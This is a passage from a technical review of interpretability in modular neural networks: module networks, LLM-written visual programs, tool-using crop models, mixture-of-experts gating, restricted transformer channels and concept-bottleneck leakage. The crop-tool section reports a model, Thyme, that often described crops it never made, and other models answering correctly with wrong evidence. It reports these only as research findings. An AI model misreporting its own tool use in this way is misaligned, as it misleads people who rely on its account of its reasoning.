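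Removing context on its own raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, the largest drop from any single change to the Graph-count model. Pretraining the modules on its own raised F1 by 0.08, and making both changes raised it by 0.19. A likely reason for the larger combined gain is that `find` learns what a dog looks like during pretraining, and removing context keeps it from drifting towards "black dog" later.

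### Label some of the outputs

Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` on another collection of pictures, in which people had already marked the objects. They used simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and trained the modules on the correct boxes as well as the correct answers. They needed labelled boxes only for this related task, not for NLVR2 itself.

They also tested this on text, with DROP, a set of passages and questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic, many of them about American football. Here, each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and the team marked the right phrases for 215 questions. A module's score is

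I = −Σ log(probability that the module gave to the phrase),

added up over all the phrases it should have picked, so lower is better. The best possible score isn't always zero. If there are three right phrases, the best a module can do is give each one a third, which comes to 3 × log 3, or about 3.3 with natural logarithms.

Training on final answers and some example programs gave a score of 11.2. Adding labels for two kinds of module, those that pick out numbers and dates, improved it to 6.5, and the model's answers got no worse (F1 went from 65.3 to 65.7). Simple rules generated these labels automatically. The other modules improved even without labels (`find` went from 13.7 to 7.6), because the module that reads a number from a phrase needs another module to supply the right phrase.

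### Include every step, but no module that can do everything

Answering "How long was the longest touchdown?" requires finding all the touchdowns and then picking the longest. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparing, only `find[touchdown]` remained, and it had to learn to find just the longest one, so its name no longer described what it did. The faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4, and answer F1 fell from 65.7 to 63.8.

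A missing step thus pushes work into whichever module is left. One safeguard is a module that can handle any question the others can't. The team tried one called `extract-answer`, which picks an answer directly from the encoded passage. Without example programs to learn from, the model with this module got a faithfulness score of 9.5, and the one without it got 6.9 (lower is better). Whenever the parser chose `extract-answer`, the readable modules got no training on that question, and the text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally. But removing the module lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8, because some questions needed something the other modules couldn't do.

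*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, explains that restricting what modules can do makes them easier to follow but limits what the model can learn, and that supervising their outputs takes more annotation. A designer who does both is doing by hand much of the work that joint training was meant to do.

### Do more faithful models generalize better?

Subramanian and colleagues found that models whose modules do their intended jobs cope better with new combinations of those modules on text tasks. They did not find this for images, though one would expect it there too.

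For text, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Training with labels for some of the module outputs raised answer F1 on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. For images, they tested on longer programs than in training, more `filter` steps, and combinations of modules that had never occurred together. The more faithful models did no better on any of these tests, and the least faithful one tended to do best. The paper doesn't explain why the text and image results differ. The image modules may not have been good enough. If each step of a program introduces errors, they accumulate in longer programs, whereas a flexible `count` module that uses the image directly can ignore the bad messages.

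*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) found another case on DROP where faithfulness and generalization improved together. A module network had learned to output only the longest field goal for `find[field goal]`. The remedy was to train the network on pairs of questions whose programs share a step and require that step to give the same output in both. For example, "How many field goals were there?" and "How long was the longest field goal?" both need all the field goals, so `find` can't return just the longest without getting the count wrong. This method needs suitable pairs of questions but no labels for the modules' outputs.

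Castillo-Bolado and colleagues got better generalization by controlling the form of the messages. On questions about photographs, modules they had trained separately scored 54.49%, compared with 54.87% for joint training. The separately trained modules reached 56.66% after the researchers redesigned them and gave each output a fixed type. To train `Find`, for which they had no labels, they attached a small temporary network that turned its output into an answer, then later discarded that network. On CLEVR, they trained with programs of up to five steps and tested on longer ones. Models with typed messages made fewer errors at every length. In these models, they kept values between 0 and 1 and computed "and" as the smaller of two values instead of their product. This matters in long programs because the minimum of five values of 0.9 is still 0.9, but their product is 0.59, and a later module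 may never have received such a low value for a confident result during training.

### Programs written by language models

Since 2022, large language models have replaced the parser. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, which gives a language model an instruction and a few example programs. The model then writes a new program that calls existing vision systems. *ViperGPT* (2023) does the same in ordinary Python. Its modules include GLIP for finding objects, MiDaS for estimating how far away things are, and BLIP-2 for answering simple questions about a picture.

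Nobody trains the modules in these systems together. Other people trained GLIP to find objects, using labelled examples, before anyone connected it to ViperGPT. So GLIP can't have developed a private code with the module that receives its boxes, and the recoding problem mostly disappears. Many of the outputs, such as a box, a number or the word "yes", are also readable on their own.

The modules can still be wrong. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a program that used a vision model to check whether each of two pictures featured popsicles. The model returned "yes" for both, although neither picture had any. The program's final answer was also wrong, but its record shows where the mistake happened.

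A wrong program is harder to notice if its answer happens to be right, and for a yes-or-no question, an arbitrary program is right about half the time. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had people check 100 programs that had led to correct answers. The programs came from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, and the questions from GQA, a standard set about photographs. A third of the programs were incorrect. (The paper's introduction gives 33% as the share that were correct, but its own breakdown of the errors fits only the abstract, which gives 33% as the share that were incorrect.)

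Checking that a program runs doesn't catch this, because, as *PropTest* (2024) points out, many programs with the wrong logic run without errors. PropTest generates tests of simple properties, such as whether a question about colour gets a colour as its answer. Panagopoulou and colleagues tested the logic on new pictures. A language model describes pictures that would have different answers to the same question, an image generator draws them, and the system picks the candidate program that answers correctly for the most pictures. In a second human check, again of programs with correct answers, this raised the share that were fully correct from 77% to 86%. However, people judged only 75% of the tests themselves correct. In one experiment, a second round of repairs slightly lowered accuracy on GQA, which the team attributed to fixing programs that had been getting right answers for the wrong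 reasons.

The catch-all module has also returned in ViperGPT, whose programs can pass a whole question to BLIP-2, a model that can answer it by itself. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) compared ViperGPT with BLIP-2 alone. With modules chosen to suit each test, ViperGPT scored 6.2 points higher on GQA and 11.1 points higher on OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge. With the same modules for every test, it led by only 2.1 points on GQA and trailed by 3.6 on OK-VQA. The study concluded that most of ViperGPT's performance seemed to come from BLIP-2. When the important line of a program is a call to BLIP-2, the reader learns about as much from the program as from any other large network that gives an answer.

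In many recent systems, a language model gives the final answer. In *pySpatial* (2026), GPT-4o writes a program that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from several pictures, rotates it or moves through it, and produces new views. A final model then answers the question. The paper calls the program "inherently interpretable", and people can inspect and edit it. But the final model also receives the original pictures, so it can answer from them without using the program's output. This is the Layer-count problem on a larger scale, and the receiver is now one of the most capable parts of the system.

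### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models decide on one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. To answer a question about a small object in a large photograph, such a model might use a cropping tool (the module), look at the enlarged crop it returns (the message), and then answer.

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, measured how often models' crops contained the object a question was about. They took the questions that two open models had answered correctly and had GPT-4o judge whether any of the crops showed the object. At least one crop did in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. In the rest, the model cropped the wrong part of the picture but still answered correctly. It still had the whole photograph and could sometimes guess from the answer options. A third model, Thyme, made real crops in fewer than 10% of its attempts and often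 wrote about a cropped image that it had never made.

Hou and colleagues' remedy was the old one, supervising the intermediate outputs. They trained a model called CodeV with the reward

R = λ₁ × (score for the answer) + λ₂ × (average score for the tool outputs),

with more weight on the answer. A judge model scored each tool output by whether it helped with the question, without seeing the model's reasoning, so CodeV couldn't earn a better score by describing a bad crop well. CodeV used its tools faithfully 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that used them. As on DROP, this cost no accuracy. Compared with a version trained on answers alone, average scores rose from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning tests and from 67.5 to 69.7 on perception tests. The version trained on answers alone drifted towards not using the tools at all.

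The improvement in faithfulness is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the judges in training and testing checked almost the same thing. Good crops also don't prove that the model used them. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) therefore applies a stricter test to DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, checking whether they respond differently to a crop that contains the object and one that misses it.

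Other recent results support this. According to *DiffuseAgent-MI* (2026), 27% of the numerically correct answers from earlier systems on a test called SciVis cited the wrong part of the image, and a training method that penalized this reduced it to 6%. *FaithEyes* (2026) varied the weight on a reward for helpful crops. Faithfulness rose until the weight reached 0.2 and then levelled off, and the team stopped there because heavier weights began to reduce accuracy. The reward depended on the share of crops that helped, not the number, so the model couldn't increase it just by cropping more often.

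*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a valid program can pass irrelevant evidence through steps that look logical, so it treats a correct final answer as incomplete evidence that the steps worked. Researchers can also check a program's intermediate values. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) uses these values to label individual reasoning steps, which would otherwise require a person to judge each sentence. These newer measurements still have no equivalent of Subramanian and colleagues' 536 hand-marked examples. They pass a crop if it contains the object, whereas in the earlier work a `find` module had to select the right boxes and leave out the wrong ones.

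## Deciding which modules run and which may exchange information

In a neural module network, a human-readable program sets the route through the modules for each question. Many modular models have no such program. Their designers fix the route in advance, train a gate to pick modules, limit what the parts of one network can exchange, or let modules compete to broadcast a message to all the others. In each case, software can accurately log which modules ran or which connections exist, but the log covers only part of the computation.

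| Arrangement | What the routing shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | which modules can influence which | anything specific to this input |
| Learned gate | which modules ran on this input, and their weights | what each module took from the input |
| Restricted channels | which parts can exchange information, and how freely | what they exchange |
| Shared workspace | which message went to every module, and who sent it | private exchanges, and what the receivers did with the message |

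A fixed pipeline might find the lungs in a scan, measure any shadows in them and then estimate the risk of disease. If the measuring module never receives the patient's medical history, the history cannot affect the measurement for any patient. But the route is the same for a healthy patient as for a sick one, so only the messages can explain why their results differ.

*Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes the early-exit network, a small departure from this. It has extra classifiers after some of its layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough. The stopping point shows how much computation the input got, and perhaps that the input was easy, but not what made it easy.

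### Gates and experts

A *mixture of experts* contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a *gate* that chooses among them for each input. The design dates from 1991 and has become common in large models because most experts don't have to run on any one input.

The gate gives each expert i a score hᵢ(x) for the input x. The model keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

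pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)),

where the sum covers only the k chosen experts. All other experts get a weight of 0. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the combined output is

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x).

With four experts, k = 2 and scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27 and the others don't run. But the outputs are vectors, and if the second expert's vector is ten times as long as the first's, it can dominate the result despite its smaller weight.

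Keeping the top k modules is a compromise between what *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) calls soft and hard routing. Soft routing, as in Stack-NMN, runs every module, so the log lists them all for every input. Hard routing turns each module either on or off, which makes the log shorter, but it has the same training problem as messages made of discrete symbols.

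### What inspection of the experts found

Gated models look promising for explanation because people could trace an error to the gate, if it chose the wrong module, or to the module itself. Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, checked what the gates and modules had learned on simple artificial data, on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes. They concluded that such models can be interpretable, but that existing designs and training methods don't guarantee it, even on data this simple.

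*Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) describes two examples of how a gate divides inputs among experts. With ten digits and five experts, the gate could have assigned two digits to each expert, but it used only three of the experts. With six kinds of clothing, six digits and six experts, one expert handled both clothes and digits.

These odd divisions led to higher test errors than divisions chosen by hand. To compare the two, the team trained each of five experts on a hand-chosen pair of digits, such as 0 and 7, and then trained a gate to choose among them. They kept the gate, replaced the experts with untrained ones and trained those. They did the same with a gate that had learned its own division. The test error was 0.08 with the hand-chosen division and 0.12 with the learned one. For the mixture of clothes and digits, the errors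 were 0.10 and 0.15.

So a better division existed, and the gate could represent it, but joint training didn't find it. The experiment is weaker evidence that *nameable* jobs help, because "zeros and sevens" is hardly a natural category and the improvement may have come from spreading the work more evenly.

### How gates collapse

The gating formula helps explain the poor divisions. For a weight w inside expert i, the gradient of the loss is

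∂L/∂w = pᵢ(x) × (∂L/∂y · ∂Eᵢ(x)/∂w).

The correction is therefore proportional to the expert's share of the output. An expert that happens to start slightly better gets a larger share and learns faster, which tends to make the gate increase its share again. An expert outside the top k gets no correction. In the extreme case, called *module collapse*, the gate sends every input to the same expert.

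*Modular Networks* (2018) measures this with entropy, −Σ p log p, which in base 2 is 0 bits when the choice is certain and 1 bit when two experts are equally likely. The entropy of the gate's choice on a single input, averaged over inputs, should be low, and the entropy of its average choice over many inputs should be high. Suppose half the pictures show dogs and half show cats. A gate that always sends dogs to one expert and cats to the other scores 0 and 1. A collapsed gate, which sends every picture to the same expert, scores 0 and 0, and a gate that gives both experts equal probability on every picture scores 1 and 1.

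Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model with 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The entropy of the gate's average choice was 1.02 bits, about what it would be if the gate used only two experts equally.

### Balanced experts without nameable jobs

Designers usually prevent collapse by adding a penalty for uneven use. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, use a common version. They add up the weight that each expert receives over many inputs, and the penalty is

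c × (standard deviation of the totals / mean of the totals)²,

where c sets its strength.

This formula doesn't depend on what the inputs show. Suppose 70 of every 100 pictures show dogs, and 10 each show cats, cars and planes. If each of four experts handles one kind, the totals are 70, 10, 10 and 10, and the penalty is 1.08c. If the pictures are instead dealt out in turn, regardless of what they show, each expert gets 25 and there is no penalty. The balancing term would thus favour an arbitrary division over one by kind. The loss on the final answer may favour the division by kind, but it doesn't require each expert to have a job that people could name either.

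In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 20-expert model, a similar penalty raised effective use from about two experts to about 16, but the error rose from 46.0% to 48.3%. When the gate could also use the experts' own computations, the penalty instead lowered the error slightly, from 45.0% to 44.7%. The team's alternative penalty encourages the gate to send pictures with similar pixel values to the same expert, though such groupings may not match a person's categories. With 15 experts for ten digits, this penalty left some experts unused, while the gate used all 15 with the balancing penalty.

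*Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) found that under a hard constraint on the gate, experts became more general and the gate no longer relied on the same experts for a given class. In *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023), trained experts specialized in subsets of a 200-class image dataset, but many classes remained split across several experts.

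### The deer expert

Researchers usually name an expert after the inputs that the gate sends it. Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested whether such names are right. They trained models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which ran on each picture. Most experts appeared from the routing to specialize in either living or non-living things, and an expert's highest-scoring pictures often came from one class, such as trucks or birds.

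The researchers then bypassed the gate, sent every picture through every expert and recorded how strongly each expert responded. One expert seemed to specialize in deer, but on a broader set of pictures covering 1,854 kinds of object, it responded to grainy textures, which the deer pictures happened to share.

The objects also had ratings on 66 qualities, derived from human judgements. In the four-expert model, the gate gave one expert high scores for animal-related, earthy or powdery, and food-related things, but that expert responded most to fine-grained patterns and to repetitive or spiky shapes. Across the four experts, the ratings described the routing much better than they described the experts, accounting for 42–54% of the variation in the gate's scores but only about 13–20% of the variation in the strength of the experts' responses.

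This test is limited because it measures response strength by the length of an expert's output vector and ignores the vector's direction, which also carries information. It also used some pictures that the gate would never have sent to that expert. Still, anyone who explained a decision by saying "the deer expert handled it" would have been wrong about what the expert detected, even with a perfect routing log.

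### Experts designed to be readable

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers typically optimize experts and routing for load balancing rather than clear meaning. The survey describes several designs, mostly from 2025, intended to change this.

MoE-X simplifies the inside of each expert by using units that output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so fewer are active at once. This is meant to make each active unit stand for a single feature.

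MONET and MxD make the experts much smaller and more numerous. They use compact factorizations to build hundreds of thousands of experts without storing a full set of weights for each. If there are about as many experts as features, each expert may need to handle only one feature. But gates with so many options are more prone to leave experts underused.

Other designs assign meanings to the routes in advance. Apollo-MoE organizes experts by language family, and THOR-MoE supplies the gate with information about the task. A reader can then tell why an input went to an expert, but not what the expert did with it.

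Gao and colleagues caution that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meaning, because an active unit can still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate scale.

### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Another approach is to run every part of the network but restrict the connections between parts. This creates *structural modularity*, meaning many connections within each part and few between parts. An explanation, however, needs *functional modularity*, where the parts do different jobs.

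In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether making the connections between modules very sparse leads the modules to specialize. Two modules each saw one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needed only one bit from the other, whether its digit was odd or even, and could leave recognizing that digit to its partner.

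If p is the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

The modularity measure Q runs from 0, when every possible link between the two modules exists, to 0.5, when none does. Networks with Q = 0.35 could look clearly modular yet have little or no specialization. By two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when p, the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist, fell below 0.01. With 100 units in each module, that meant fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. By the third measure, specialization rose more gradually but was still weak until p fell below about 0.11.

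*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a larger study by the same researchers, found that modules also specialized more when they were small, when few links connected them and when the two digits were unrelated, and less when both modules could see both digits.

Specialization also changed while the network ran. One test used a small classifier trained to recover each digit from a module's internal state. Before the modules communicated, each mostly held information about its own digit. With many links between modules, this specialization dropped sharply as soon as they exchanged information. A label like "the module that reads the left digit" could therefore become wrong from one step to the next.

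### Growing modules and switching them off

Designers can also let modules form during training and identify them afterwards. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* with agents trained by *reinforcement learning* (learning from rewards) to move around small grids.

Every unit in the network had a position, and training penalized each weight w by log(1 + (d − a)|w|), where d is the distance between the units it connects and a is a constant. Training also swapped units' positions to shorten important connections. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into clusters of units. A detection algorithm then grouped the units by how strongly they were connected and how closely their activity rose and fell together.

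To find out what a module did, the team effectively disabled it by setting all its parameters to −50. In one three-dimensional grid, disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a task where the agent had to reach the right key, it cut up and down moves by 95%. The modules were less clearly separated in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one cut vertical moves by 91% but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%.

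These interventions are better evidence that the modules do separate jobs than a diagram of their connections would be. The task probably made the work easier to divide, because each object's horizontal and vertical coordinates arrived as separate inputs and each direction had its own actions. The results also don't explain how a module chooses between up and down.

Modularity reduced average rewards by 0.8% in the key task and by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, measured at the point where modules emerged. But simpler wiring can reveal mistakes. In a network trained to play Pong, Soligo and colleagues noticed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The agent was relying on the opponent's habit of following the ball, so it would have played badly against a different opponent. Retraining without that input reduced performance only slightly.

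### The price of restricting a language model

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) restricted the channels inside a small language model. Language models are usually *transformers*, which keep a vector for each *token*, a word or part of a word. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each has several *heads* that can select different information. Feed-forward layers then process each token's vector separately. Normally, all these layers add their results to the same vector, which makes it hard to tell what each layer contributed.

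The new model divides the vector into two streams. Attention writes only to one, and feed-forward layers write only to the other. Within the streams, each head has its own slice, and the designer chooses how freely the slices mix. Under the partly mixed scheme, called Kronecker mixing, the new slice for head k is

yₖ = Σₕ Wₖₕ xₕ,

where xₕ is the slice from head h and Wₖₕ is a single number. With six heads, the 36 numbers form a small table of how strongly each head feeds into each other head.

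| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | 2.42 | |
| one number per pair of heads | free | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| none | free | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| none | none | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The percentages are increases in *validation loss*, the average −log p of the correct next token in text kept out of training. With natural logarithms, the rise of 0.20 in the last row means the geometric average probability of the correct token fell by about 18%, and the rise of 0.06 for the partly mixed version means it fell by about 6%.

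Kerce and Fox give the model's size as 29 million parameters in their abstract and about 23 million in their description of the experiments. They round the largest increase in loss to 8% and attribute it to fully independent heads, but that version also separates the feed-forward layers. Separating the attention layers alone raises the loss by 3.3%. These increases are measured against a baseline that already has two streams. In another comparison, with different training, dividing the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, so the full increase over an ordinary transformer is probably larger than the table suggests.

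Restricting the channels seemed to encourage specialization. With independent attention, one head reached 48.3% accuracy at finding the word that a pronoun or description referred to. In the unrestricted model, this ability was spread across several heads, which reached about 25–30%.

However, the table of connections leaves out a lot. Its numbers are fixed after training, so they are the same for every sentence and can't explain a particular prediction. Each head's slice also contains 86 numbers with no stated meaning. Even in the most restricted version, the calculation of which tokens a head attends to uses information from all the heads. In the partly mixed version, the feed-forward layers also mix the slices freely, so information can move between them in ways the table doesn't show.

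### Broadcasting one message to every module

A *shared workspace* holds one message at a time and sends it to every module. In *CTM-AI*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system from language models, image and audio models, and other tools. They based it on the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of consciousness in which no central controller decides which module acts.

To judge whether a speaker in a video is being sarcastic, the system might work like this:

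1. Separate modules examine the words, the face and the sound. Each writes a short summary in English and questions for the others.
2. Each module scores its own message. The score is relevance + confidence + 0.2 × surprise.
3. The system draws one message at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The probability of message i is exp(sᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/β), where sᵢ is its score and β controls how much chance matters.
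4. If the winning score is above a threshold, the message becomes the system's output. Otherwise, every module receives it and adds it to its memory.
5. The winner forms direct links with other modules that scored highly. Linked modules answer one another's questions, and the next round begins.

CTM-AI reached 72.28% accuracy on MUStARD, a sarcasm detection test. Its record of broadcasts is unusually readable. The output is a winning message, so the record shows which module produced it and its exact text, as well as the messages every module received in earlier rounds.

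But the direct links are designed to bypass the broadcasts, so the sound module's winning message may depend on information from the face module that was never broadcast. Yu and colleagues call broadcasts "conscious" communication and exchanges over the direct links "unconscious". These exchanges are in text, so a fuller log could include them, but the broadcasts alone can omit the evidence that determined the answer.

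The competition can also mislead a reader. Suppose the three messages have scores of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 53%, 36% and 11%, so a message can win mainly by luck. Each module scores its own message, so a high score doesn't show that the message was correct. Every module also receives every broadcast, whether or not it uses it, so finding out whether a broadcast mattered would require replacing it and rerunning the later rounds.

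## Limiting messages to named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, the message is a list of scores for concepts that people already use, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". The sender scores each concept from the input, and the receiver decides from the scores alone. People label the training examples with the true concepts as well as the right answers, which rules out most of the ways the sender could recode the message. But a score can match its label and still carry information about something other than the named concept.

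### From an x-ray to a grade

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used this design to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds in photographs. The x-ray model scored ten findings that radiologists use, then predicted how severe the arthritis was on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird model scored 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wings, then chose among 200 species.

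The team compared three ways to train the modules. Let s(x) be the sender's scores for an input x, r the receiver, c the true concepts and y the right answer. L_c measures the error in the concepts and L_y the error in the answer.

- *Independent* training sets the sender to minimize L_c(s(x), c) and the receiver to minimize L_y(r(c), y). The receiver practises on the true concepts and first encounters the sender's scores when the finished model runs.
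- *Sequential* training prepares the sender in the same way, then sets the receiver to minimize L_y(r(s(x)), y). The receiver can therefore adapt to the sender's usual mistakes.
- *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimize L_y(r(s(x)), y) + λL_c(s(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. If it is 0, the result is an ordinary network whose scores needn't mean anything.

| Training | X-ray grade, typical error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
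|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its last figure comes from simple classifiers that the team trained to predict the concepts from its internal activity. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

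The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds changed. The team pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and so on many training backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to the concept.

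### Correcting a concept by hand

If the x-ray model marks a bone spur as present but a radiologist sees that it is only a flaw in the image, the radiologist can change that score to "absent" and let the receiver recalculate. The same procedure supports statements like "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". Such statements describe the model and don't imply that widening the joint would cure the patient.

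Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing scores with true labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, though that test was optimistic because it assumed that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

The independently trained x-ray model did best when the team replaced all ten scores with the true concept values, probably because its receiver was trained on true concepts. A jointly trained version with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse with the true values, because its receiver had learned to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

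Anyone correcting a concept must also choose what number to put in. The bird model's receiver used unbounded scores, which have no exact value for "present", so the team substituted a typical high or low score from the training data. A version that passed probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but it got 22.4% of species wrong instead of 19.9%.

### A correct score that gives away the answer

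Suppose c₁ and c₂ are two independent facts, each true half the time, and the answer y is "yes" if at least one of them is true. A sender might score c₁ like this:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | Score for c₁ | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| false | true | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| true | false | yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| true | true | yes | 0.9 | 1 |

The score is always right when rounded to 0 or 1, so it would get 100% on a test of concept accuracy. But 0.1 always means "no" and anything higher always means "yes", so the receiver can answer from this one score and ignore c₂.

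We can measure the surplus with information theory. Since y is "yes" three quarters of the time, its entropy H(y), a measure of uncertainty, is 0.81 bits. The *mutual information* I(a, y) is the average amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty.

The score leaves no uncertainty about y, so it carries all 0.81 bits. If we know only c₁, y is certain when c₁ is true, but when c₁ is false, y is equally likely to be true or false, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The average uncertainty left is 0.5 bits, so c₁ carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The score therefore carries 0.5 bits more than c₁, the fact it is named after, and all of the extra information comes from c₂.

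Because of this surplus, an accurate correction can cause a wrong answer. When only c₂ is true, the score is 0.4 and the receiver correctly answers "yes". If someone checks c₁, finds it false and sets the score to 0, the receiver wrongly switches to "no".

Such scores can lower the total loss in joint training, especially if c₂ isn't on the list of concepts. A receiver given only c₁ has an average loss of at least 0.35 nats (0.5 bits). Raising a quarter of the scores from 0.1 to 0.4 removes that loss and increases the average concept loss by only 0.10, so the leak lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 3.4. A larger λ penalizes large differences between scores more heavily, but scores of 0.10 and 0.11 would convey just as much information and add only 0.003 to the concept loss, provided the receiver could learn to use such a small difference.

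In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained models on this "or" task. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the answer than like the concept they were named after. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a case in which even concepts irrelevant to the answer lead to high accuracy, because their scores leak.

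### Measuring the surplus

Parisini and colleagues define two scores for leakage. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i, or CTL, compares what its score ĉᵢ reveals about the answer with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

For c₁ in the example, this is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. The *interconcept leakage* of a pair, or ICL, asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

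ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose the score for c₂ is always exactly 0 or 1. The score for c₁ has an entropy of 1.5 bits and shares 0.5 bits with the score for c₂, so the first term is 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41. The true facts are independent, so the second term is 0 and the leakage is 0.41. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over its pairs of concepts.

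The team tested whether these scores predict how badly a model handles true concepts. They trained a new receiver on the true concepts, gave the same concepts to the model's own receiver, and took the difference in accuracy. The correlation between CTL and this shortfall was statistically significant on all eight datasets, ranging from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for pictures of simple shapes. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five of the eight. For an older measure, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so a low leakage score does not guarantee that a particular model will respond well to corrections.

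Ordinary accuracy can miss the problem. Two of the team's models, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on answers. When the true concepts replaced each model's own concept scores, the first model's answer accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's concept scores had already been right when rounded, as in the "or" example.

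Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different quantity,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

which is what all the scores together reveal about the answer to somebody who already knows all the true concepts. In the "or" example it is 0, because c₁ and c₂ settle the answer between them. If c₂ weren't on the list, it would be 0.5 bits. This measure detects information that the list as a whole lacks, but it can miss a score that contains another concept's information, which would still mislead anybody reading that score. It is also hard to estimate. In tests on artificial data the estimates generally fell as the researchers put in less leakage, but a few came out negative, which is impossible for the true value.

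### Four causes and some advice

The first cause that Parisini and colleagues identified was weak supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but never to zero. When λ was roughly 10 or higher, some models stopped learning the task properly, and in others leakage increased again.

A second cause of leakage is that a message can carry more information than the concepts need. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a message reporting its probability can take countless values. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, even at their best settings.

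The third is an incomplete list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy findings such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts that aren't in the list, so the model may learn to encode them in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

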